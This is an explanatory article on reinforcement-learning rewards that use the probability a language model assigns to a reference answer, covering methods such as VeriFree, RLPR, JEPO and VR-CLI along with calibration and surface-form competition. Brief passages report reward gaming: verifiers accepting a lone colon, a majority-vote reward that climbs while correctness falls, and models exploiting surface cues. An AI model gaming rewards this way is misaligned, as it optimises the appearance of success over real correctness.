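# Rewarding a language model for the probability it gives to the right answer

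## What is being maximized, and what it is meant to measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting the next token throughout a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further, and many of the methods they use at that stage try to raise the probability that the model gives to a reference answer, an output already known to be correct for a given question. Some methods reward the model for reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. Others search for a better prompt, or train the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the answer.

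The rise in probability is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because the model may have become better at that kind of problem or may only have learned the usual wording and format of the answers. The interpretation depends largely on whether the reference answer was already used in whatever raised the probability.

### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer, called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it and on the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. A good model should give the token "Charles" a high probability, and then give "Darwin" a high probability once "Charles" is part of the text.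 If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the likelihood of "Charles Darwin" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Products of many numbers below one soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 is about −0.92. The logarithm is zero for an answer the model is certain to give and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Halving the probability always lowers the logarithm by about 0.69, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

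Longer answers tend to score lower in either form. A twenty-token answer in which every token has probability 0.8 has a likelihood of only about 0.01, although the model gives each token a higher probability on average than in the Darwin case. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the nth root of the inverse likelihood, where n is the number of tokens. Lower is better. The perplexity of "Charles Darwin" is √(1/0.4), or about 1.58, and that of the longer answer is 1.25. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are not strictly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

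A likelihood also applies to one particular wording of an answer, not to the idea it expresses. Most of the missing half of the probability after "Charles" may have gone to "Robert", Darwin's middle name. If "Charles Robert Darwin" has probability 0.36 and plain "Darwin" 0.15, the model gives the right man a total of 0.91 but the reference answer, "Charles Darwin", only 0.4. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*: valid wordings, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed total probability, so a correct answer can look unlikely. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all the synonyms minus the probability of the one wording that counts.

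### Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. For reasoning tasks, each output is a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, followed by the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a set of rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format but did not constrain how the model reasoned. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't need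 a second network to estimate how good an output is. If 4 of 16 outputs are right and only correctness counts, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the correct ones and less likely to produce outputs like the rest, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. This training raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

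### Three signals that are easy to confuse

GRPO works with any number as the reward, and papers in this area use at least three quite different ones, sometimes under similar names.

A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a sampled answer is correct and returns a verdict, usually 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found many errors in these verdicts. A verifier that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit the survey cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. Language models used as verifiers tend instead to accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

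Using the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward removes the need to sample an answer. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the model write its reasoning trace, append the reference answer, and measure the probability the model assigns to it. When only one string is correct, this probability equals the average score that an exact-match verifier would give over many sampled answers. The two signals differ when several wordings are correct.

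The reward can also be the model's confidence in its own answer, which requires no reference answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses such a measure as the only reward in GRPO. The measure is higher when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few candidates than when it spreads them evenly. Other methods reward agreement with the majority among the model's own sampled answers.

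One question can show how the signals differ. A car covers 8 kilometers in 5 minutes; how many kilometers does it cover per minute? The reference answer is "8/5", and the verifier accepts any expression equal to it in value. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Reasoning trace | Sampled answer | Verifier's verdict | Likelihood of "8/5" | Confidence in the sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
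| Divides 8 by 5, in decimals | 1.6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Divides 5 by 8 by mistake | 0.625 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Divides 8 by 5, keeps the fraction | 8/5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A reward for confidence favors the mistaken trace. The verifier gives the two correct traces the same reward, while the likelihood of the reference answer gives one nine times the reward of the other, even though their arithmetic is the same. This problem also arises in practice. *RLPR* (2025), which also rewards the probability of the reference answer, reports that the likelihood of the whole string is too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms, and averages over tokens instead.

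Still, a reward computed from the reference answer is tied to the truth in a way that confidence is not. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) separates the two families for this reason. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed rewards drawn from confidence or from majority votes and concluded that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution, making likely answers more likely. That helps where the model's initial preference is usually right, but over longer training, accuracy in the paper's experiments rose and then fell. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept climbing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns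 that confidence can drift away from correctness under optimization. Confidence and majority-vote rewards don't use the reference answer, so they cannot mark the second row of the table as wrong.

### Competence and surface cues

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with a student who lacks competence but passes a test by cheating, and a well-prepared student who fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, arguing that neither a pass nor a failure on a single test settles whether a model has a capacity, since a failure may be due to the format of the prompt.

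For training methods, a workable definition of competence at a task is that the model succeeds on new questions without the help it had in training, whether that help was a tuned prompt, a worked solution or the answer itself. These conditions help exclude success that comes from memorizing answers or relying on the help.

A model can also raise the likelihood of the reference answer without the ability the task should test, by relying on surface cues such as wording, format or answer frequency. Multiple-choice tests contain many of these cues. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that doesn't see the question could still pick the soda can because it is the only drink. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the options alone reached 87% on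 HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a related benchmark. On MMMU Pro, where each question has ten options and an image, they reached 51% without seeing the question or the image.

A model that picks the right answer from the options alone is not always relying on a superficial cue. It could also reason that the other three items do not degrade, guess that the question was about recycling, and choose the can. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes do infer the missing question, so a high score from the options alone does not show whether a model used a cue or inferred the question. Questions held back from the same collection are not new enough to tell, since they will usually contain the cue too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020)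 defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. An informative test therefore needs questions where the cue is missing or points to a wrong answer.

### Calibration and two kinds of confidence

Raising the likelihood of an answer changes the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and the two may not change together. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual measures of calibration. Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is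 the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then answers ten more with 30% confidence and gets three right. Its expected calibration error is 0.1, the average of the gaps of 0.2 and 0, and its Brier score is 0.23. If the model instead gives every answer 50% confidence, which is its overall accuracy, the calibration error falls to zero, but its confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this loss by worsening to 0.25, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

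"Confidence" has two common meanings. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which anyone with access to its token probabilities can read. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, the expected calibration error was 0.50 by token confidence and 0.78 by stated confidence. Stated confidence is not always the worse signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached different results, and shows that the better signal can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

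Token confidence also has the problem that the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris") and taking the share of the largest group as the confidence. A method that raises the likelihood of reference answers directly changes token confidence. Its effect on the confidence the model states has to be measured separately.

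### What can change, and whether the answer is already in it

The probability a model gives to a reference answer can rise because the model reasons differently before answering, because its context changes, or because training has moved its predictions toward those of a better-informed teacher. The exposure to the answer differs in each case.

When a model reasons before answering, it matters when the reference answer is introduced. Zhou and colleagues have the model write its reasoning trace from the question alone, then use the reference answer for scoring. The answer still affects the weights, because each update uses a score computed from it, and part of the update trains the model directly to produce it after the trace. If the same question comes up again, the model has already been adjusted toward its answer. Other methods put the answer in the context before the model writes its reasoning,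 so the answer can directly influence the whole trace.

Prompting changes what the model reads and its activations, but not its weights, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A search procedure tries many prompts and keeps those that give the reference answers to a set of training questions the highest scores. Those answers therefore at least indirectly influence which prompt is chosen, even if none of them appears in it. This influence may be harmless. An instruction to give authors' names without middle names would raise the probability of "Charles Darwin" well above 0.4 without telling the model anything about biology. A line saying that the answer is usually Darwin would raise it further. Jurafsky and Martin also report that worked examples with incorrect answers can still improve results, which suggests that part of the gain from a prompt comes from showing the task and its format.

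Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that is deliberately given extra information. The teacher copy sees the reference answer or a full worked solution, while the student copy sees only the question and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities. The deployed model will never have that extra information in its context. The student may have learned to solve the problem, or only to write as though it had the solution, and its likelihoods on the training questions can look the same in either case.

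## Turning the probability of an answer into a reward

Zhou and colleagues call their method VeriFree because it uses the probability of the reference answer instead of a verifier.

1. The model reads a question and writes several reasoning traces (eight in the main experiments), stopping each where the final answer would begin.
2. The training program appends the reference answer to each trace.
3. The model processes the combined text in a single pass, which yields the probability of every token of the reference answer. This is cheap, because the text already exists and the model doesn't have to generate it token by token.
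4. The product of those probabilities is the trace's reward. The program compares it with the average reward of the other traces for the same question, then updates the weights.

The join in step 2 needs care because the way text splits into tokens depends on what comes next. A trace cut at the wrong character can become a sequence of tokens that the model did not produce. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the trace one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer. Training became unstable when they cut at the end of the tag instead. Other methods, including *RLPR* and *GeneralThinker* (2026), let the model finish its own answer and then replace it with the reference. *GeneralThinker* uses the logarithm of the probability as a reward.

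### Why the probability equals an average verdict

Write q for the question, z for a trace, a for the reference answer, and p(a | q, z) for the probability of the reference answer once the model has written the trace. A verifier that accepts only the exact string a gives a sampled answer y a reward of 1 if y = a and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for the trace is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its verdict:

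Σ p(y | q, z) × [1 if y = a, otherwise 0] = p(a | q, z)

Only one term in the sum is nonzero, and that term is the probability reward. Averaged over traces, the two rewards therefore give the same training objective. If the verifier also accepts "1.6" for "8/5", the sum has a second nonzero term, which the probability reward leaves out.

The two rewards agree on average, but the probability reward is less noisy. Suppose that half the traces for a question lead to the reference answer with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.6. The verifier's rewards then average 0.4 and have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the traces, which is the useful signal for training. The other 0.20 comes from randomly sampling an answer after each trace. The probability reward has only the first part, because it uses the exact chance of success instead of a sampled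 answer. Statisticians call this replacement Rao-Blackwellization. Zhou and colleagues prove that it never increases the variance of the gradient estimate. In their runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VeriFree reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than training with a verifier.

### The two terms of the gradient

The model's weights affect the reward in two ways: they determine which traces the model tends to write, and how it answers after a given trace. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected reward fastest, has a term for each. With the probability reward, a sampled trace contributes

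p(a | q, z) × [∇ log p(z | q) + ∇ log p(a | q, z)]

where ∇ log p marks the direction that makes a piece of text more likely. The first term makes the trace more likely and the second makes the reference answer more likely after that trace, both in proportion to the reward. With the log-probability reward, the contribution becomes

log p(a | q, z) × ∇ log p(z | q) + ∇ log p(a | q, z)

The first term still reinforces the trace. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so here too the training program first subtracts the average reward of the other traces. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that if the model wrote no trace, only this term would remain.

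In the second formula, the supervised term has full weight however poor the trace is. Zhou and colleagues object to this, using the example of a trace that counts 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability update would still train the model to write "6" after that trace, and so to disregard its own reasoning. If "6" has probability 0.01 after the trace, VeriFree gives the supervised term only a hundredth of the weight. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the full weighting is why earlier log-probability methods had done worse. The danger also depends on the coefficient by which Tang and colleagues multiply the supervised term, which they keep at or below about 0.01 for short answers and raise to about 1 for long ones.

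If the reference answer has a probability near zero after every trace, both of VeriFree's terms nearly vanish and the model learns almost nothing, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out. A log-probability reward still distinguishes a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. This difference matters most for long answers, whose likelihoods are tiny.

### Averaging over traces before taking the logarithm

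If a model writes one trace z for a question q, its probability of giving the reference answer a is the average of p(a | q, z) over the traces it might write. JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), a method from Tang and colleagues, aims to raise the logarithm of that average. The plain log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which by Jensen's inequality is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, suppose a question has two equally likely traces, one giving the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01. The average probability is 0.455, with a logarithm of −0.79, but the average of the two logarithms is −2.36, almost entirely because of the second trace.

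JEPO narrows this gap with a multi-sample bound. It draws n traces, averages the probabilities of the right answer given each trace, and then takes the logarithm. The expected result never exceeds the true value and approaches it as n grows. In the example, it is −2.36 with one trace, −1.57 with two and −1.05 with four.

The bound also changes how much credit each trace gets. To score a trace, JEPO takes the logarithm of the group's average probability and subtracts the same quantity computed without that trace. A bad trace is therefore penalized only slightly if another trace in the group is good. In a group made up of one good and one bad trace from the example, the good one gets +3.82 and the bad one −0.68, whereas the plain log-probability reward would give +4.50 and −4.50.

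Tang and colleagues tested both versions on MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, using Llama 3.1 models. With four traces per question, the multi-sample version did better on held-out problems than the single-sample version and about as well as reinforcement learning with a verifier that recognizes equivalent expressions. On written proofs, which no simple program can check, models trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. JEPO trains the model to raise that likelihood, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at proving things.

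### Averaging over tokens

*RLPR* averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. This can reverse the ranking of two traces, as in this invented example with a three-token answer.

| | Token probabilities | Average | Product | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.008 | −4.82 |
| Trace B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | −2.08 |

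Trace A has the higher average, while trace B has the higher product and logarithm. Suppose the answer is "x = 6", with one token for each symbol. After trace A, the model is nearly sure to write "x =" but then almost never writes "6", so it gets the question wrong about 99 times in 100. After trace B, it writes the exact reference answer one time in eight. The average still gives trace A the higher reward, because it gives credit for predicting "x =", which any trace would lead to.

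The improbable token may only be a matter of wording, as when the reference says "roughly" where the model would say "about". Trace A may then be the better one, but the product lowers its reward because of a synonym. *RLPR* uses averages for this reason. Changing one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but barely changes the average.

The problem with averages grows with the length of the answer. In a twenty-token answer, raising the probability of the one decisive token from 0.01 to 1 adds 0.99 to the sum of the probabilities. Raising the probability of each of the other nineteen by 0.06 adds 1.14. A trace that makes the phrasing slightly more probable can therefore receive a higher reward than one that gets the answer right. Direct Reasoning Optimization, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, gives more weight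 to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most from trace to trace. This reduces the influence of boilerplate, which is about equally probable after every trace, although the probability of a word that has synonyms can also vary a good deal.

The average has worked well in practice, but the product has been unreliable. When *RLPR* switched to the product and changed nothing else, its Qwen2.5-7B model's score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva, which contains quantitative science questions. Both results are below the model's scores before training, 41.4 and 37.6. VeriFree avoids this drop by training only on questions whose reference answers have fewer than seven tokens. In a controlled comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the two rewards led to similar accuracy on mathematics with short answers.

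### Measuring the reward against a baseline

A reference answer can be likely whatever the trace says, for example because it is a common word or because the question makes it easy to guess. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of one answer from 0.90 to 0.92 and of another from 0.10 to 0.40. The first answer has the higher probability, but the second trace raised its answer's probability by more. *RLPR* therefore also scores the reference answer without the reasoning, subtracts that from the score with reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero.

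*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) applies the same idea to fiction, where no verifier could exist. The method is called VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement). One model reasons about a novel and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the model then measures the perplexity of the real next chapter, with and without the plan. If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.5, the improvement is 2.5%. Improvements below 0.05% get a reward of 0, and those of 2% or more get the full reward of 1, with two reward levels in between. Before training, plans from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made the real chapter slightly less likely on average.

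The copy that does the scoring never changes, so the trained model cannot raise its reward by memorizing the chapter's wording in the scorer's weights and has to put something useful in the plan. The planner does get some information about the answer, because its input includes a synopsis of the coming chapter and a sketch of the whole book made from summaries of every chapter. But the scorer gets the same material with and without the plan, so the improvement measures only what the plan adds. The most useful evidence is separate from the reward and comes from human readers, who preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every measure.

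A plan can also help by giving advice that would suit any chapter. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found a lot of repetition in traces from models trained with VR-CLI. It therefore also subtracts the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from a different book, which made the plans more diverse.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pretraining, where the reference answer is the next token of an ordinary document. The model writes a short thought before predicting that token. The reward is the token's log-probability with the thought, minus its log-probability without the thought under a slowly updated copy of the model. Training updates the model only through the tokens of the thought and has no supervised term. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks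 rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the ordinarily pretrained one 39.9.

Subtracting the baseline in this method shows whether thinking helped at all, but it doesn't change the update. Each thought's reward is compared with the average reward of thoughts about the same token, which all share one baseline. If two thoughts give log-probabilities of −1 and −2 and the baseline is −3, the rewards are 2 and 1, and each differs from their average by one half. Without the baseline, the rewards are −1 and −2, and the differences are the same.

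A baseline does affect training when another operation follows the subtraction, as with VR-CLI's thresholds. *RLPR* sets negative values to zero, so all traces worse than no reasoning earn the same reward, however harmful they are. Leaving out the baseline lowered its scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva.

Baselines can also assign credit within a long sequence of steps, such as when an agent searches the web several times before answering. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.10 before a search and 0.45 after the model reads the results, an information-gain reward credits that search with 0.35. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct would credit every search equally. Because a search is meant to find the answer, its results may state it outright. The gain therefore measures the model's success at finding the answer and is weak evidence of its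 ability to work the answer out.

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) scores the steps of a reasoning trace in a similar way. It measures how much each step raises the log-probability of the rest of a reference solution, compared with a version in which the preceding reasoning is masked. The model writes the reference solution itself, with the answer in its prompt. The model still generates the scored trace from the question alone, but the reward now depends partly on how well the trace fits reasoning written with the answer available.

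### Results for VeriFree and RLPR

Both methods have matched or slightly beaten training with a verifier. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests covering many academic subjects, and the seven benchmarks in the lower rows cover general and mathematical reasoning. The verifier is a trained language model in the VeriFree rows and a set of rules in the *RLPR* rows.

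| Method and starting model | Test | Before training | With a verifier | With the probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-4B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-8B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-8B-Base | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| *RLPR*, Gemma2-2B-it | Seven benchmarks | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
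| *RLPR*, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Seven benchmarks | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| *RLPR*, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven benchmarks | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

These scores come from new questions, answered without seeing the reference, so they are better evidence of competence than a higher likelihood on the training set would be. There is also some evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data and still saw mathematics scores improve, and *RLPR* used no mathematics questions in its main runs. On Minerva, however, the 8-billion-parameter VeriFree model's score fell from 38.2 to 30.5, while the model trained with a verifier reached 39.0.

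*RLPR* also compared the rewards with human judgments. Annotators marked eight responses to each of 100 questions, half general and half mathematical. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule-based verifier scored 0.95 at separating right from wrong responses in mathematics, but only 0.61 on general questions. A verifier model trained for the purpose scored 0.92 in mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The average token probability beat that model on both sets, even when computed with a Qwen2.5 model of only half a billion parameters. The strength of probability rewards on general questions is therefore partly due to the weakness of the verifiers available there.

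Zhou and colleagues go further and propose the probability of the reference answer as a measure of reasoning ability. Over training, its average had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. But both tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. The correlation does not show that, at a given point in training, the model reasons better about the questions where it gives the reference answer a higher probability.

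### One wording as a stand-in for many

All these rewards are based on the probability of a single string, so surface form competition becomes a problem for training. The model can increase its reward just by learning to phrase answers as they are phrased in the dataset. Holtzman and colleagues described the problem in 2021 for the task of choosing among fixed options. They divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, so that common phrases lost their advantage. This correction does not help here because all traces for a question share one reference string. It would be the same for each trace, and it would not move any probability from the other correct wordings to the reference.

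The direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all correct wordings. Tang and colleagues note that this is usually impractical, because someone would have to list them. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a small scale with mathematics problems, where a stronger model proposed equivalent answers and a program checked them. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the enlarged set improved results slightly. Short mathematical answers have few variants, so the benefit could be larger for answers in ordinary prose.

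In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to encourage other wordings of the reference answer without listing them. Their reward is the average token probability of the reference answer, plus a bonus that depends on the answer the model itself gives after the same trace. If the model's answer scores lower than the reference, but by no more than a tenth of the reference's score, the bonus is a small fraction of the difference. They reason that two answers that are almost equally likely after the same trace probably mean the same thing. For example, if the reference scores 0.80 and the model's answer scores 0.75, the difference of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.08, and the default settings give a bonus of 0.0005.

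That test for equivalence is imprecise. A model may give "6" and "7" nearly equal probabilities, and the wrong answer then earns the bonus too. If the model gives its own correct wording a higher probability than the reference answer, it earns no bonus.

The method seems to spread probability more widely. Huang and colleagues had another language model reword the reference answers, and found that their trained model gave both the originals and the rewordings a higher likelihood than a model trained with *RLPR* did. The benchmark gains are harder to attribute to the bonus. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the method averaged 46.5, against 37.0 for *RLPR*. Huang and colleagues also report results without the bonus on three of these tests. The published *RLPR* model averages 52.8 on those three, the new setup without the bonus 59.2, and the full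 method 62.6, so about two thirds of the improvement came from something other than the bonus.

The average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 51.3, mostly because of a seven-point gain on AIME 2024. Without AIME 2024, the average rose by only 0.2 points. AIME answers are whole numbers, so there is almost no way to reword them.

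## Which rewards keep confidence accurate

Suppose a dataset contains many copies of an ambiguous question, with A recorded as the answer in 70% of them and B in the rest. A calibrated model would give A a probability of 0.7. The form of the reward determines whether training moves the model to 0.7 or past it.

Let p be the probability the model gives to A, and 1 − p the probability it gives to B. The probability reward then averages 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises in a straight line until p reaches 1. The log-probability reward averages 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p). Its slope, 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7 and negative beyond it. The last column of the table gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better in every column.

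| Probability given to A | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | Brier score, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.61 | −0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.76 | −0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | −∞ | −0.30 |

The same holds for any number of possible answers. The average probability reward is a weighted average of the answers' true frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the model reaches that maximum by putting all its probability on the most frequent answer. The average log-probability reward falls short of its maximum by Σ f ln(f/p), where f is an answer's true frequency and p is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when p equals f for every answer. The log-probability is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but the plain probability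 is not.

Rewarding a verifier's verdict has the same weakness, because the average reward is also linear in the model's probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue from this linearity that training on correctness alone ends with all the probability on a single response. They show that such a distribution is optimal, but it isn't the only optimal one, because any split of probability between two correct responses gives the same average reward. Certainty is also fine when the answer is right, but it is harmful on questions where the model cannot tell which answer is right. Ma and colleagues reason that extreme confidence learned on the training questions carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

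Small changes to the logarithm can also break the guarantee. Some methods divide the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers do not dominate training. If A has one token and B has three, B's weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and the best probability for A rises from 0.7 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation treats the 70% as a frequency across a population of questions. A real training set usually has one recorded answer per question, and the model is trained on the same answer on every pass. For that question the frequencies are 100% and 0%, so the log-probability reward is also highest at complete certainty. If a model can memorize its training answers, the reward pushes it toward complete certainty about them. The reward can encourage calibration only where the model can't memorize each question and has to treat similar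 ones alike.

This is why Nakkiran and colleagues base their account of calibration on the loss for new text. If a model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would improve its log-probability score. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible, then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. As predicted, base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, across sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

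A proper scoring rule gives weaker results when the test questions differ from the training questions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained models to choose among listed options, using the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores. Training made only about one and a quarter passes over 12,800 items, which leaves little room for memorization, but the expected calibration error on the test set was still between 0.07 and 0.14. Much of that error is probably because more than half of the test items came from sources absent from training. Their main model can run its layers for several rounds before answering. Its confidence kept rising after most answers had stopped changing, and its calibration error grew from 0.082 after three rounds to 0.093 after eight.

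A second assumption concerns the reasoning trace, since the log-probability reward applies to each trace separately and not to the average over traces. Suppose that 70% of the traces for the ambiguous question conclude A and 30% conclude B, and that after each trace the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The average probability of A is then 0.696, which is almost perfectly calibrated. But the token confidence after any single trace is 99%, while the sampled answer matches the record only about 58% of the time. The log-probability reward averages −1.94 for this model, against −0.61 for one that gives A a probability of 0.7 after every trace. JEPO averages over traces before taking the logarithm, so with enough traces it would give the two models nearly the same reward.

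Reasoning also interferes with the mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues describe. To adjust its confidence in an answer, a model must be able to predict, before writing, how often it will end up at that answer. That is hard when the answer depends on a long derivation, and they found that base models lost their reliable calibration when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the response styles.

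### Accuracy and perplexity under each reward

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards directly on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with 3 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short mathematical answers. The other two, with about 50,000 training examples each, have long answers and no verifier. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof is a set of written proofs.

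The rewards they tested were correctness, the probability of the reference answer, the logarithm of that probability, and versions of the last two averaged over tokens. They also ran JEPO, and supervised fine-tuning on the answers without a reasoning trace. Each cell below gives three results for the short-answer datasets: the percentage of problems solved when the model always picks its most likely token, the percentage solved when it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the perplexity of the reference answer after one trace.

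| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 16.6 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 5.2 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Correctness | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 |
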